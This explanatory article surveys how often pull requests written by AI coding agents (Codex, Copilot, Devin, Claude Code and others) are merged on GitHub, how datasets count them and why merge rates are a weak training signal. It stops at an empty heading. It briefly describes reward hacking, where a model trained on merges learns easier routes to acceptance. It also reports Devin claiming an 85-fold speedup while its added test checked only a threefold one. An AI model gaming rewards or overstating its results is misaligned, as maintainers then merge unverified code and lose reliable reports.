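# Merge rates of pull requests written by AI coding agents, as feedback and as a training signal

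## What is an agent-authored pull request, and what does a merge record?

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a code repository, which stores a software project's files and their history. GitHub, the largest platform for hosting repositories, shows the change line by line, along with a written description and a discussion. The pull request stays open until someone merges it, which adds the changes to the repository, or closes it without merging. The project's maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse changes.

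People wrote the code in pull requests for most of GitHub's history, but since 2025 AI coding agents have written a fast-growing share of that code. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that takes a task in plain language, edits the files in a repository, runs its tests and submits the result. The best known are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent, Cognition's Devin, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Jules. An agent pull request is one whose code came mainly from an agent, regardless of whose account opened it. The operator is the person who gave the agent its task.

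Researchers compare agents by their merge rate, the share of their pull requests that people merge. A company that trains coding models could use the same outcomes as feedback. How much either can learn from these outcomes depends first on what GitHub records when a pull request is opened, changed, and merged or closed.

### From task to merge

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of speed improvements that agents proposed to public projects, describes one case in detail. In the repository of Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, a function that lists free appointment slots took around six seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges, and somebody asked Devin to fix it.

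GitHub's record of a pull request doesn't always include the operator's request to the agent. GitHub keeps the request if the operator assigns the agent to an issue, which is an entry in the project's public list of bugs and feature requests. But a prompt typed into the agent's own application stays with the company that runs the agent. The Cal.com pull request, for example, doesn't include the prompt, only a link to the session on Devin's site and the address of the person who made the request.

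The agent then works on a branch, a separate line of the project's history where edits don't affect the main version. It saves its work as commits, each a snapshot of the files with a message, an author and a time. GitHub stores only the commits that reach it, so it has no record of attempts that the agent abandoned or that the operator reviewed and discarded. Devin's change replaced a nested loop, whose running time grows with the square of the number of items, with a faster lookup. It added 37 lines and removed 24 in one product file, and added 49 lines of tests in another file.

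A pull request can open as a draft, which marks the work as unfinished and blocks merging until someone declares it ready for review. GitHub logs when this happens. Copilot's agent opens a draft as it starts work, so its failures are visible, but a Codex user can inspect the finished change before deciding whether to open a pull request.

Once the code is on GitHub, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the changes before the project accepts them (Kumari, 2026, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*). *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists typical checks: whether to-do notes were left in the code, whether the formatting is consistent, and whether the new code breaks existing functions or fails to work with connected programs. GitHub stores the name, result and time of each check. A pass means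 only that the code satisfied the project's checks, including any the agent wrote. Devin's description claimed that runtime fell from about six seconds to about 70 milliseconds, an 85-fold gain, but the test it added only required the function to finish in under two seconds. If the old code took six seconds on that test's workload, a gain of just over threefold would have passed.

Three minutes after the Cal.com pull request opened, a maintainer suggested tightening the limit to one second, which a sixfold gain would still have met. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the pull request opened. Qi and colleagues note that nobody in the thread reported repeating the speed measurement. GitHub keeps each review comment with its author, time and line of code, as well as each reviewer's formal verdict (approval, a request for changes, or a plain comment)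 and any further commits the agent or its operator makes in response. It does not publish how long a reviewer looked or whether anyone ran the code.

GitHub records which account merged a pull request, the time of the merge and the resulting commit. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one, so the main history no longer separates the agent's lines from a person's corrections. The record also doesn't include how the person who merged the pull request was related to the work. In the Cal.com case, the requester's address and the merging account's handle share a first name, so the maintainer who accepted the change was probably also the operator who had requested it, though a colleague approved it too.

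GitHub has no field for the reason a pull request was merged or rejected, and maintainers can close one without explanation. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance fixes by agents and found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections. The fixes came from version 4 of AIDev, the public dataset of agent pull requests used in most research on the subject. A pull request may also be closed because the operator withdrew it, a newer version replaced it, or a maintainer copied its code into the project by hand. An open pull request has not yet been accepted or rejected, and may never be.

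### Whose account opens it

Copilot's agent, Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the operator's account, so GitHub lists a person as the author. In those cases, readers can identify the agent from incidental marks, such as a branch name that begins with the product's name or a commit line that credits Claude as co-author. Operators can remove these marks or turn them off.

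The account that opens a pull request affects how accurately agent-authored pull requests can be counted. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of pull requests in public repositories, labels its numbers for Jules, the Copilot agent and Devin as exact and its number for Codex as an estimate. The account also affects who can approve the change. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but when a bot is the formal author, this rule applies to the bot rather than its operator. A project that wants to stop the operator from approving needs another rule. Reviewers may also treat a change differently depending on whether its named author is a colleague or a bot.

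### How many there are

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on activity across its platform, appeared on 28 October 2026 and covers the twelve months to 30 September. Its most repeated finding is that agents "start" 40% of pull requests, as Constantin (2026) puts it in *GitHub Universe*. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) explains this as the share of pull requests that began from an agent's first draft. That share rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, when agents started 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March.

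According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, GitHub counts a pull request if its first draft came from an agent GitHub could detect. GitHub treats the total as a minimum and makes no claim about the share of code lines. This standard is looser than authorship, since a change that an agent drafted and a person then rewrote counts in full. A change that a person began and an agent finished presumably does not count, and neither does agent code that an operator pasted in without leaving a mark.

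Judging by the same figures, GitHub may have missed many agent pull requests. If 110 million was more than 40% of September's pull requests, the total was below 275 million, and up to 165 million of them showed no sign of an agent. The corresponding number for March is roughly 90 million. Either people and other software proposed far more changes in September than in March, or much of the growth came from agents that GitHub did not recognise. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the company named no single cause for the rise in activity, which sped up around June. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), relaying the technology publication The Information, shows that agent pull requests were already rising before then, from about 4 million in September 2025 to over 17 million in March 2026.

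The measured share is lower in other populations. Amplifying found agent marks on 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October 2026, whereas the Octoverse totals generally include private repositories too. A Harvard study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton attributed 10.8% of their pull requests to agents as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. GitHub's own share was 17% at the time. New repositories may explain part of that gap. @IT reports that they produced about 55% of all commits on GitHub since June, and a sample of companies observed since 2021 would tend to miss them.

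The Octoverse report says that in February 2026 people merged 83% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, against about 86% of those without. By September the agent figure had risen to 90%, while the figure for pull requests without agents had not changed. Better models could explain the rise, but so could a growing number of small new repositories in which one person both sets the task and merges the result. @IT gives no breakdown that would separate the two explanations. GitHub excluded spam, its own staff and identifiable bots from its data, and @IT does not explain how it treated agents with bot accounts.

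### Reward, reinforcement learning and proxy

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The training program scores the model's output with a number called a *reward* and adjusts the weights to increase it. For code, the simplest reward is 1 if a change passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails any of them. The reward can also come from a person's rating or from a second model that predicts such ratings. A single number doesn't explain why the output received it. A change that fails because of a typing error gets the same 0 as one based on a misunderstanding of the whole task.

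*Reinforcement learning* uses rewards to change a model's behaviour. It looks for weights θ that maximize E[r(x, y)], where r is the reward, x a task, y the change that the model writes for it, and E the average over many tasks and attempts. In a common method, the model tries the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to these distances. Over thousands of tasks, the model acquires whatever habits the rewarded attempts share, including habits that did not contribute to their success.

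A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one wants. The developer of a coding model wants changes that are correct, useful and easy to maintain a year later, but no one can measure all of this when a change is submitted. Merges are easy to record, so a developer could use them as a proxy, setting the reward r to 1 for a merge and 0 for a refusal. However, a maintainer may merge a faulty change, or turn down a sound one because the project's plans have changed. Reinforcement learning optimizes only r, so if there is an easier way to get merges than writing good changes, the model can learn that instead. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

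Merges are still an attractive signal, partly because there are so many of them. People merged 1.3 billion pull requests on GitHub in the year covered by its Octoverse report. A model's developer pays only to collect these decisions, which maintainers make anyway, whereas a company that hires programmers to grade code pays for every judgement. People make most merge decisions, so merges can reflect things that tests do not cover, such as whether a feature was worth having. They also come from work on real projects, while benchmark problems usually have a tidy statement and a fixed answer. Companies do seek data from real use. In a notice alongside *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, GitHub says that from April 24 it will train its models on individual Copilot users' inputs, outputs and code snippets unless they opt out, but the notice does not mention merges.

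### What decided acceptance before agents

A decade before agents arrived, research on pull requests found that maintainers respond to more than the code. Tsay and colleagues (2014), whose work Qi and colleagues summarise, analysed 659,501 pull requests and found that a submitter's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. Favouritism may explain this, but someone who has worked with a project for years also knows what its maintainers want and probably writes changes that fit it better. A correlation across existing pull requests cannot fully separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues (2022) studied abandoned pull requests and found that the reason contributors gave most often was that the maintainers had not answered.

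Wyrich and colleagues (2021) found that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from humans, and other researchers documented complaints from maintainers that bot activity was noise. Bots at the time were mostly simple programs with narrow jobs, such as proposing updates to the software libraries a project used. Dependabot, the best known, closes its own pull request when a still newer version appears, which counts as a failure to merge even though no maintainer rejected it. The gap of 36 percentage points therefore combines any effect of the sender's identity with the effects of the kind of change and of bots closing their own pull requests, so it cannot show how maintainers would have treated the same patch from a person.

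## How are agent pull requests counted, and how often are they merged?

GitHub has no field that marks a pull request as an agent's work, so calculating a merge rate for agents first requires identifying their pull requests by a bot account, a branch name, a trailer (the commit line that credits the agent) or a stock phrase in the description, such as "Generated with Claude Code". Searching for just one of these signs misses agents that leave only the others.

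### The datasets and dashboards

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, July 2025) introduced the AIDev dataset, with 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened by 22 June 2025. It identified Devin's pull requests by the agent's bot account, those from Codex, Copilot and Cursor by their branch names, and Claude Code's by the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the description. Codex opened 90% of the pull requests, although OpenAI had launched it only five weeks before the cutoff. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, February 2026) described a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and a cutoff of 1 August 2025. Version 4 of the dataset, from which Qi and colleagues took their speed fixes, has about 2.7 million pull requests.

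Most studies analyse a subset of the February 2026 version rather than these full collections. The subset has 33,596 pull requests, under 4% of that version, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to repositories, and researchers treat their number as a rough measure of popularity. Only the subset includes review comments, line-by-line changes and a full history of events. A language model also labelled each of its pull requests by task, such as feature, bug fix or documentation.

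The search terms in AIDev came largely from PRarena, a public leaderboard that Albert Avetisian runs. The programmer Willison (2025) explains in *aavetis/PRarena* that a script queries GitHub's search service every three hours and records how many pull requests each agent has opened and how many of those have been merged. PRarena shows each agent's merge rate both for all its pull requests and for only those marked ready for review. Willison's own searches on 1 October 2025 returned 1.9 million pull requests for Codex (84.2% merged), 247,000 for Copilot (61.5%), 146,000 for Claude Code (84.2%) and 35,400 for Jules (78.5%).

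Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard by researchers from ETH Zurich, first collects every public pull request opened since 15 May 2025 and then classifies each one, so it can report on people and ordinary bots in the same way as agents. When mnmueller (2025) announced the dashboard on Hacker News that July, in *Show HN*, it already covered more than 10 million pull requests. Agents had submitted about 7% of them, but only 1 to 2% of those in popular repositories.

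*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, April 2026) presents a dataset of about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Codex opened roughly 1.1 million pull requests in those months. To keep it from dominating, the dataset includes between 14,000 and 21,000 from each of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules and Devin) and a similar number from people. This gives enough cases to study the agents with fewer pull requests, but the sample can't show how common each agent is. Repositories did not need a minimum number of stars to be included.

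The sources disagree most about Claude Code. Willison's search found 146,000 of its pull requests by October 2025, and he warned that even this was far too low. A copy of the LogicStar table from May 2026 lists only 17,009. On 31 October 2026, Amplifying found Claude's marks on 19.8% of that day's public pull requests, about five times as many as it found for Codex. Claude Code may well have grown that much, but differences in detection alone could produce a large gap. Amplifying's companion page, *Coding Agents*, warns that large counts based on declared attribution can swing by 30 to 40% between runs.

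### What a search of pull requests misses

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, measured part of what these searches miss. Their October 2026 study covers infrastructure code, the configuration files that set up servers, networks and access rights. They collected 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They classed a pull request as a disclosed agent's if an agent's account had opened it or its metadata carried an agent's signature. They then checked the commits of all the others against 14 rules for trailers, stock phrases and agents' email addresses, and classed any pull request with a matching commit as a silent agent's. They attributed the remainder to ordinary bots if the account was a bot's, and otherwise to people.

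The study found 27,842 silent agent pull requests and 10,779 disclosed ones, so a search of pull request metadata would have missed 72% of the total. Silent pull requests still credit the agent in their commits, so the term doesn't imply that anyone tried to hide it. From June 2025, the number of disclosed pull requests stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month, while the number of silent ones kept growing and overtook it in November. Datasets that rely on metadata searches therefore cover a shrinking share of agents' work. Even the commit search misses code that an operator submitted with no trace of the agent, so some agent work is still counted as human.

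Barrak and colleagues found that, within the same repository, agent pull requests were merged less often than human ones. The merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for undisclosed agent pull requests and 10.4 points lower for disclosed ones. In the overall figures, which don't adjust for repository, undisclosed agent pull requests had the highest merge rate at 87.4%, compared with 78.9% for human pull requests and 76.3% for disclosed agent ones.

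The result for silent agents reverses because they work mostly in repositories with high merge rates. People's merge rate was 86.2% in repositories with silent agent pull requests and 75.6% in the others. The overall human rate of 78.9% combines the two groups, with more than two-thirds of the weight on repositories without silent agent pull requests. Comparing silent agents only with people in the repositories they share shrinks the agents' lead from 8.5 percentage points to 1.2, before any other adjustment.

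Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people despite a lower rate in every repository, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a lenient repository merges 95% of human pull requests and 91% of agent ones, while a strict repository merges 70% and 66%. Agents send 90 of every 100 of their pull requests to the lenient repository, and people send 30 of every 100 of theirs. The agents' overall rate is 0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 66 = 88.5%, and the people's is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70 = 77.5%. The agents' rate is 11 points higher overall, although it is 4 points lower in each repository.

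Barrak and colleagues used a regression that gives every repository its own baseline and also controls for the size of the change, the month and the configuration tool. Controlling for size, month and tool alone reduced the silent agents' lead only from 8.5 to 6.2 points, so the repository baselines account for the reversal. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In a second analysis, they removed demonstration projects and capped each group at 50 pull requests per repository to limit the influence of the busiest repositories. Silent agents then trailed people by 2.1 points and disclosed agents by 8.4.

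Reviewers might judge a change more harshly when they can see that an agent wrote it. Disclosed agents might also work with less supervision. The rates for individual products support the second explanation, but they aren't adjusted for repository and don't settle the question. People merged 86.6% of pull requests when developers pushed Copilot's commits under their own names, against 70.3% when Copilot's agent opened them itself. These two routes differ in whether a developer chose to submit the change, as well as in disclosure. Claude's rate was between 88% and 90% whether or not its use was disclosed. A disclosed Claude pull request usually comes from a developer's account with a credit in the description, so disclosure doesn't usually change who submits the work. If reviewers were judging changes more harshly because of the label, Claude's rate should have dropped too.

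Ordinary bots can also distort the comparison. They opened 111,192 of the pull requests in the study, and people merged only 51.8% of those, mostly because newer updates replaced older ones. If Barrak and colleagues had counted every pull request without a disclosed agent as human, the "human" merge rate would have been about 71%, and the disclosed agents' rate of 76.3% would have appeared more than five points higher than people's.

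### Merge rates in popular repositories

The most widely used figures come from the AIDev subset of 33,596 pull requests, whose data end on 1 August 2025. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, report that people merged 24,014 of them, or 71.5%. The rates for the five agents are far apart:

- Codex: 82.6% (18,004 of 21,799)
- Cursor: 65.2% (1,005 of 1,541)
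- Claude Code: 59.0% (271 of 459)
- Devin: 53.8% (2,595 of 4,827)
- Copilot: 43.0% (2,139 of 4,970)

The overall merge rate of 71.5% mostly reflects Codex, which opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests (65%) and accounted for 18,004 of the 24,014 that were merged. Without Codex, the rate falls to 50.9%, because people merged 6,010 of the other 11,797. The unweighted average of the five agents' rates is 60.7%, but it gives Claude Code's 459 pull requests as much weight as Codex's 21,799. Only the overall rate describes the full set of pull requests that maintainers of these projects received. None of the three rates describes a typical agent, because the agents differ too much for any one of them to be typical.

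The 71.5% merge rate also counts undecided pull requests as failures. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that maintainers or operators had closed 21.6% of the pull requests in the same data without merging them, and that 6.9% were still open. Excluding the open ones raises the merge rate to 76.8% (71.5 ÷ 93.1).

### The choice of denominator

LogicStar calculates the merge rate as a share of closed pull requests, reasoning that an open one is either still under review or forgotten, and that neither indicates success or failure. Popescu and colleagues use all pull requests, because one that stays open may mean the agent failed to solve the problem and still took up a developer's time.

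The choice of denominator can decide whether an agent appears better or worse than people. LogicStar's table lists 204,823 pull requests from Cursor, of which 134,423 had closed and 112,562 had merged. Cursor's merge rate is 83.7% of closed pull requests, above the human rate of 80.3%. But about a third of its pull requests were still open, and its rate is 55.0% of all those opened, well below the human rate of 71.6%. The choice of denominator also explains most of the apparent conflict between LogicStar's merge rate for Copilot, 77.4%, and the 61.5% from Willison's searches. Dividing LogicStar's merges by all the pull requests Copilot opened gives 62.5%, about one percentage point above Willison's figure.

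Excluding open pull requests can also bias the merge rate, because merges and refusals take different lengths of time. In the first version of AIDev, Li and colleagues found that Devin's pull requests took a median of 2.2 hours to be merged and 93.9 hours to be refused. Counting only the closed ones among Devin's recent pull requests would therefore include most of the merges but miss many later refusals. Copilot had the opposite pattern, with a median of 17.2 hours for merges and 4.6 hours for refusals. GitHub's *Octoverse* figures use a fixed waiting period of two weeks, which applies equally to every agent, although a slow project may need longer to decide.

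Drafts create a larger difference between agents, since Copilot's failures appear on GitHub and Codex's often don't. For this reason, LogicStar advises great caution in using merge rates to measure agents' quality. Suppose two equally skilled agents each attempt 100 tasks and write 60 changes worth merging. The first opens a pull request for every task, so its merge rate is 60%. The second shows its work to its operator before opening a pull request. The operator discards 30 of the bad changes, so the agent opens only 70 pull requests and has a merge rate of 86%.

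PRarena's "ready" rate removes part of this difference by excluding draft pull requests, but it still doesn't count the changes that Codex users threw away. Excluding drafts may also inflate Copilot's rate, since failed attempts that nobody marked ready aren't counted.

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept only closed pull requests from the AIDev subset that had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator, in repositories with permissive licences. This left 7,156 of the 33,596 pull requests, including about 44% of Copilot's but only 9% of Codex's. Merge rates in the filtered set were 77.9% for Codex, 74.5% for Cursor, 71.9% for Claude Code, 68.0% for Copilot and 61.6% for Devin. The gap between Codex and Copilot was about 10 points, compared with almost 40 in the full subset.

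Part of that narrowing comes from removing open pull requests, of which Copilot had an unusually large share. The licence filter may also have contributed. Still, most of Codex's high merge rate came from pull requests that nobody had discussed on GitHub. Many of them may have been good, and their operators may have checked them elsewhere, but they are weak evidence of how Codex's work fares when another person examines it.

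### Popular repositories and lenient ones

Most agent pull requests go to repositories that few people follow. In Popescu and colleagues' sample from the summer of 2025, 75.3% of Codex's pull requests and 75.7% of Jules's went to repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of human ones. Repositories with at least 100 stars received 2.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 14.3% of Devin's and 25.0% of human ones. The AIDev subset, with its threshold of 100 stars, therefore leaves out nearly all of Codex's activity. The subset is useful because it covers the projects where an outside maintainer is most likely to judge the change, but it doesn't represent how people mostly use these agents.

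A repository's popularity affects some agents' merge rates more than others'. LogicStar reports that agents' rates generally drop in more popular repositories, while the human rate is steadier. Popescu and colleagues found that Codex's rate barely varied with the number of stars, whereas Jules's fell in the repositories with the most stars. Copilot, Devin and humans all had their highest rates in the middle popularity group. In the most popular group, Copilot's rate was about 27 percentage points below the human rate. Operators' earlier screening of Codex's changes could explain why Codex differs, since it leaves fewer bad changes for project maintainers to reject.

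Repositories with the same number of stars can still differ a great deal in how readily they merge. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, tried to separate this from the differences between agents. In July 2026 they published an analysis of 9,428 closed agent pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, with data up to 20 November 2025. Their statistical model estimates the probability p that people merge a pull request as

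log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + agent + period + repository.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a merge. The repository term adjusts for each project, and is positive if the project merges pull requests more readily than average and negative if less readily. Setting this term to its average gives each agent's predicted merge rate in a typical repository: 84.3% for Claude Code, 73.5% for Codex, 63.9% for Cursor, 59.6% for Copilot and 43.0% for Devin.

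Before the adjustment, Codex had by far the highest merge rate, with 5,451 of 6,057 pull requests merged (90%), compared with 166 of 219 (76%) for Claude Code. The model reverses their order, much as it did for silent agents and people, probably because some repositories merged a great many Codex pull requests and rejected almost none, which raises the raw rate far more than the adjusted one. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues interpret Claude Code's position as a sign of stronger performance, but 219 pull requests are too few to rank it against Codex. The difference between the two isn't statistically significant, although Claude Code's lead over Copilot, Cursor and Devin is. The model also doesn't account for how many changes operators discarded before opening a pull request, so a higher rate could reflect a better agent or a more selective operator.

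The table below compares the main results. The second-to-last column shows LogicStar's count of merged pull requests divided by all the pull requests it lists as opened. The last column comes from Amplifying, which sampled pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026.

| | Ehsani and colleagues: all opened, to August 2025 | Pinna and colleagues: closed after a review or comment, to July 2025 | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: closed, adjusted for repository, to November 2025 | Logicstar: closed, copy of May 2026 | Logicstar: all opened, same copy | Amplifying: small sample, May–June 2026 |
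|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 73.5% | 93.4% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 63.9% | 83.7% | 55.0% | 66.4% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 59.6% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 80.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 43.0% | 74.1% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| Jules | – | – | – | 93.0% | 86.7% | 43.3% |
| People | – | – | – | 80.3% | 71.6% | – |

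Devin ranks last or close to last in every column. Claude Code ranks first to third, mostly on small samples. LogicStar's and Amplifying's merge rates for Jules differ by more than 40 percentage points, even when both are calculated over all opened pull requests. Amplifying publishes a rate once it has at least 40 pull requests from at least 15 repositories, after capping how many it counts. At that minimum, chance could shift a rate like Jules's by about 15 points in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The cap may explain much of the rest, because it reduces the influence of repositories that accept Jules's changes in bulk.

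LogicStar's figures may also be older than the date of the copy. The table lists 2.08 million pull requests from Codex, only slightly more than the 1.9 million Willison found in October 2025. Its total for all authors is about 37.5 million, which the dashboard would have reached around December 2025 if it had kept growing at the pace of its first two months. The table is therefore safer to treat as data for 2025 than for 2026.

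### Documentation and features

People merge agent pull requests more often when they change documentation than when they add features. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, the rates were 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for features. Routine chores had the highest rate, 84.0%, and performance improvements had the lowest of the common tasks, 55.4%. Ehsani and colleagues' counts for the full subset show a similar order, with 84% for documentation and about 71% for features. The gap also holds within each agent, with documentation and feature rates of 92% and 81% for Codex, 71% and 54% for Devin, and 61% and 38% for Copilot.

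Maintainers may apply a lower standard to documentation because a mistake in it can't break a program. Language models also write explanations well. Li and colleagues favoured the second reason, partly because Codex (88.6%) and Claude Code (85.7%) had higher merge rates than people (76.5%) for documentation in the first version of AIDev, in repositories with more than 500 stars. Claude Code's figure comes from only 14 pull requests, of which people merged 12. A lower standard for documentation should help people as well as agents, so it wouldn't explain why Codex had a higher rate than people. But the comparison doesn't adjust for repository, and the documentation tasks that operators give to Codex may be simpler than those people do themselves.

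Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in acceptance. That is reasonable for their filtered sample, where acceptance rates for documentation and features differed by about 16 points, as much as those of the best and worst agents. But task type doesn't explain the much wider gaps between agents in the full subset, where the mix of tasks accounts for essentially none of the 40-point difference between Codex and Copilot. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and only 20% of Codex's, but if Codex had had Copilot's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 83%.

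Some agents' merge rates differ on the same kind of task. Pinna and colleagues made 64 such comparisons between pairs of agents, and six differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Five of the six were for bug fixes, where Codex's merge rate was 83.0%, Cursor's 80.4% and Devin's 45.6%.

AIDev's task labels are uncertain because a language model assigned them from each pull request's title and description. Barrak and colleagues used a different model and also gave it the changed configuration code. When they checked 20 rejected agent pull requests that it had labelled as documentation, 13 of the labels were wrong, often because the documentation accompanied a new feature. AIDev's labels may be more or less accurate than these. Random errors of this kind would mix features in with documentation and make their merge rates look closer than they are.

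### Changes over time

Agents have improved since mid-2025, but merge rates reflect this poorly. Pinna and colleagues fitted a straight line to each agent's weekly merge rate between December 2024 and July 2025. Devin's rose by 0.77 percentage points a week, from around 60% to around 80%, although the weekly rates varied widely around the line. The other agents' rates stayed roughly level, but most of those agents had only 11 to 19 weeks of data, which left little time for a trend to appear.

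The different starting dates also affect comparisons between agents. Devin's overall rate includes its weaker early months, before Codex existed. When Pinna and colleagues restricted the data to the 11 weeks that all five agents shared, Devin's rate rose from 61.6% to 68.0%, level with Copilot's.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tested whether agents' pull requests are merged more often as a project gains experience with agents. They divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts. The adjusted merge rates were 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each part might last a week in one repository and two months in another, so this comparison can't show whether newer models do better.

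GitHub's own figure rose seven points between February and September 2026. In Amplifying's small 2026 sample, Copilot's merge rate is 80.5%, about 18 points higher than LogicStar's counts give for all the pull requests Copilot opened. Better models might be the reason. Maintainers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, and operators may have become more selective about what they submit.

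The mix of agents has also shifted, which can change the overall merge rate even if no agent's own rate changes. In the AIDev subset, Codex pull requests outnumbered Claude Code's by 47 to 1, and the two agents' combined merge rate was 82%. By late October 2026, Amplifying was counting about five Claude-marked pull requests for every one from Codex. With that mix and each agent's 2025 rate, the combined rate would be 63%. Claude Code's rate seems to have risen since then, so this isn't a forecast. But the 71.5% figure can't be carried over to 2026, because a different agent produces most of the pull requests that year.

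### Agents and people

In the first comparison with people, Li and colleagues used pull requests from the same popular repositories. By 22 June 2025, 76.8% of human pull requests had been merged, against 65.3% of Codex's, 52.5% of Claude Code's, 51.4% of Cursor's, 48.9% of Devin's and 38.2% of Copilot's. Many of the agents' pull requests were only weeks old, and about 30% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 7% of the human ones. Among closed pull requests, the merge rate was 83% for humans, 75% for Codex and 54% for Copilot. This narrows Codex's gap with humans from 11.5 points to 7 and Copilot's from almost 39 to 28, but the agents were behind on both measures.

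Using the same repositories doesn't make the two groups fully comparable. Devin's 2,729 pull requests came from 130 repositories, while the human sample covered 818, so a few unusually strict or lenient projects could have changed Devin's rate a lot. The human sample may also contain ordinary bots. Li and colleagues describe removing the coding agents from it but don't mention removing bots, and 22% of its pull requests were chores or changes to the build system, the kind of work that update bots do, compared with 4% of Codex's. Any bots probably lower the human rate, which would make people's real lead over the agents larger than it appears.

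Broader samples favour the agents more. Popescu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex had higher merge rates than people in the summer of 2025 and that Copilot and Devin had lower ones. In LogicStar's sample of closed pull requests, Codex, Jules, Claude Code and Cursor had higher merge rates than people. Both samples include very large numbers of repositories with no stars, where the agent's operator is often the only person involved and merges the change. The samples show how often agents' work is merged across GitHub, but not whether a maintainer with no stake in the change would prefer an agent's pull request to a person's.

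The comparison by Barrak and colleagues comes closest to answering that, because it compares agents with people in the same repository and accounts for the month and the size of the change. It covers only infrastructure code, and they note that developers' experience and the quality of the changes can still differ within a repository. For most kinds of change, including new infrastructure, modifications and bug fixes, silent agents' merge rates were not significantly different from people's. Silent agents fell behind mainly on version upgrades, where the gap reached 11.6 points. A manual check of ten rejected upgrades found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced another three. Disclosed agents were 6 to 12 points behind people on nearly every kind of change.

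Comparing agent and human pull requests will become harder as more people work with agents. After Barrak and colleagues excluded disclosed agents and ordinary bots, 12.3% of the pull requests that appeared to be human still had traces of an agent in their commits. Agent-written code that leaves no trace is counted as human, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups.

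## Who merges agent pull requests, and how closely do they look?

The person who merges an agent's pull request is often the one who asked for it. Qi and colleagues checked who merged the performance fixes in their sample, which covers repositories with more than 100 stars up to 24 October 2025. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the operator's account, and that same account merged 306 of their 370 accepted fixes (81% for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code).

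Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, so GitHub always shows a different account merging them. That account may still belong to the operator, as it probably did in the Cal.com case. Self-merges are therefore visible for only the other three of the six agents, yet they make up 49% of the 625 fixes that people merged. The true share is higher if any operators of Copilot, Devin or Jules merged fixes they had requested.

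### Minutes from opening to merge

Operators made 209 of the 306 self-merges within an hour of opening the pull request, and 97% of these fast merges contain no text from any person. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to keep a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks whether the audio matches a stored copy but never stores that copy, so the program still recomputes the data each time it draws decoded audio.

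The owner may have spent more than four minutes on the change, since a Codex user can inspect it before opening the pull request. If the owner did read it, they missed an error visible in 19 lines.

Comparisons of speed between agents have the same problem. In the AIDev subset of popular repositories, Nachuma and Zibran found that the median time to a decision was under one hour for Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. Copilot opens a draft pull request before writing the code, so its time includes the writing, while Codex's time can exclude both the writing and the operator's first inspection.

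### What "no recorded review" means

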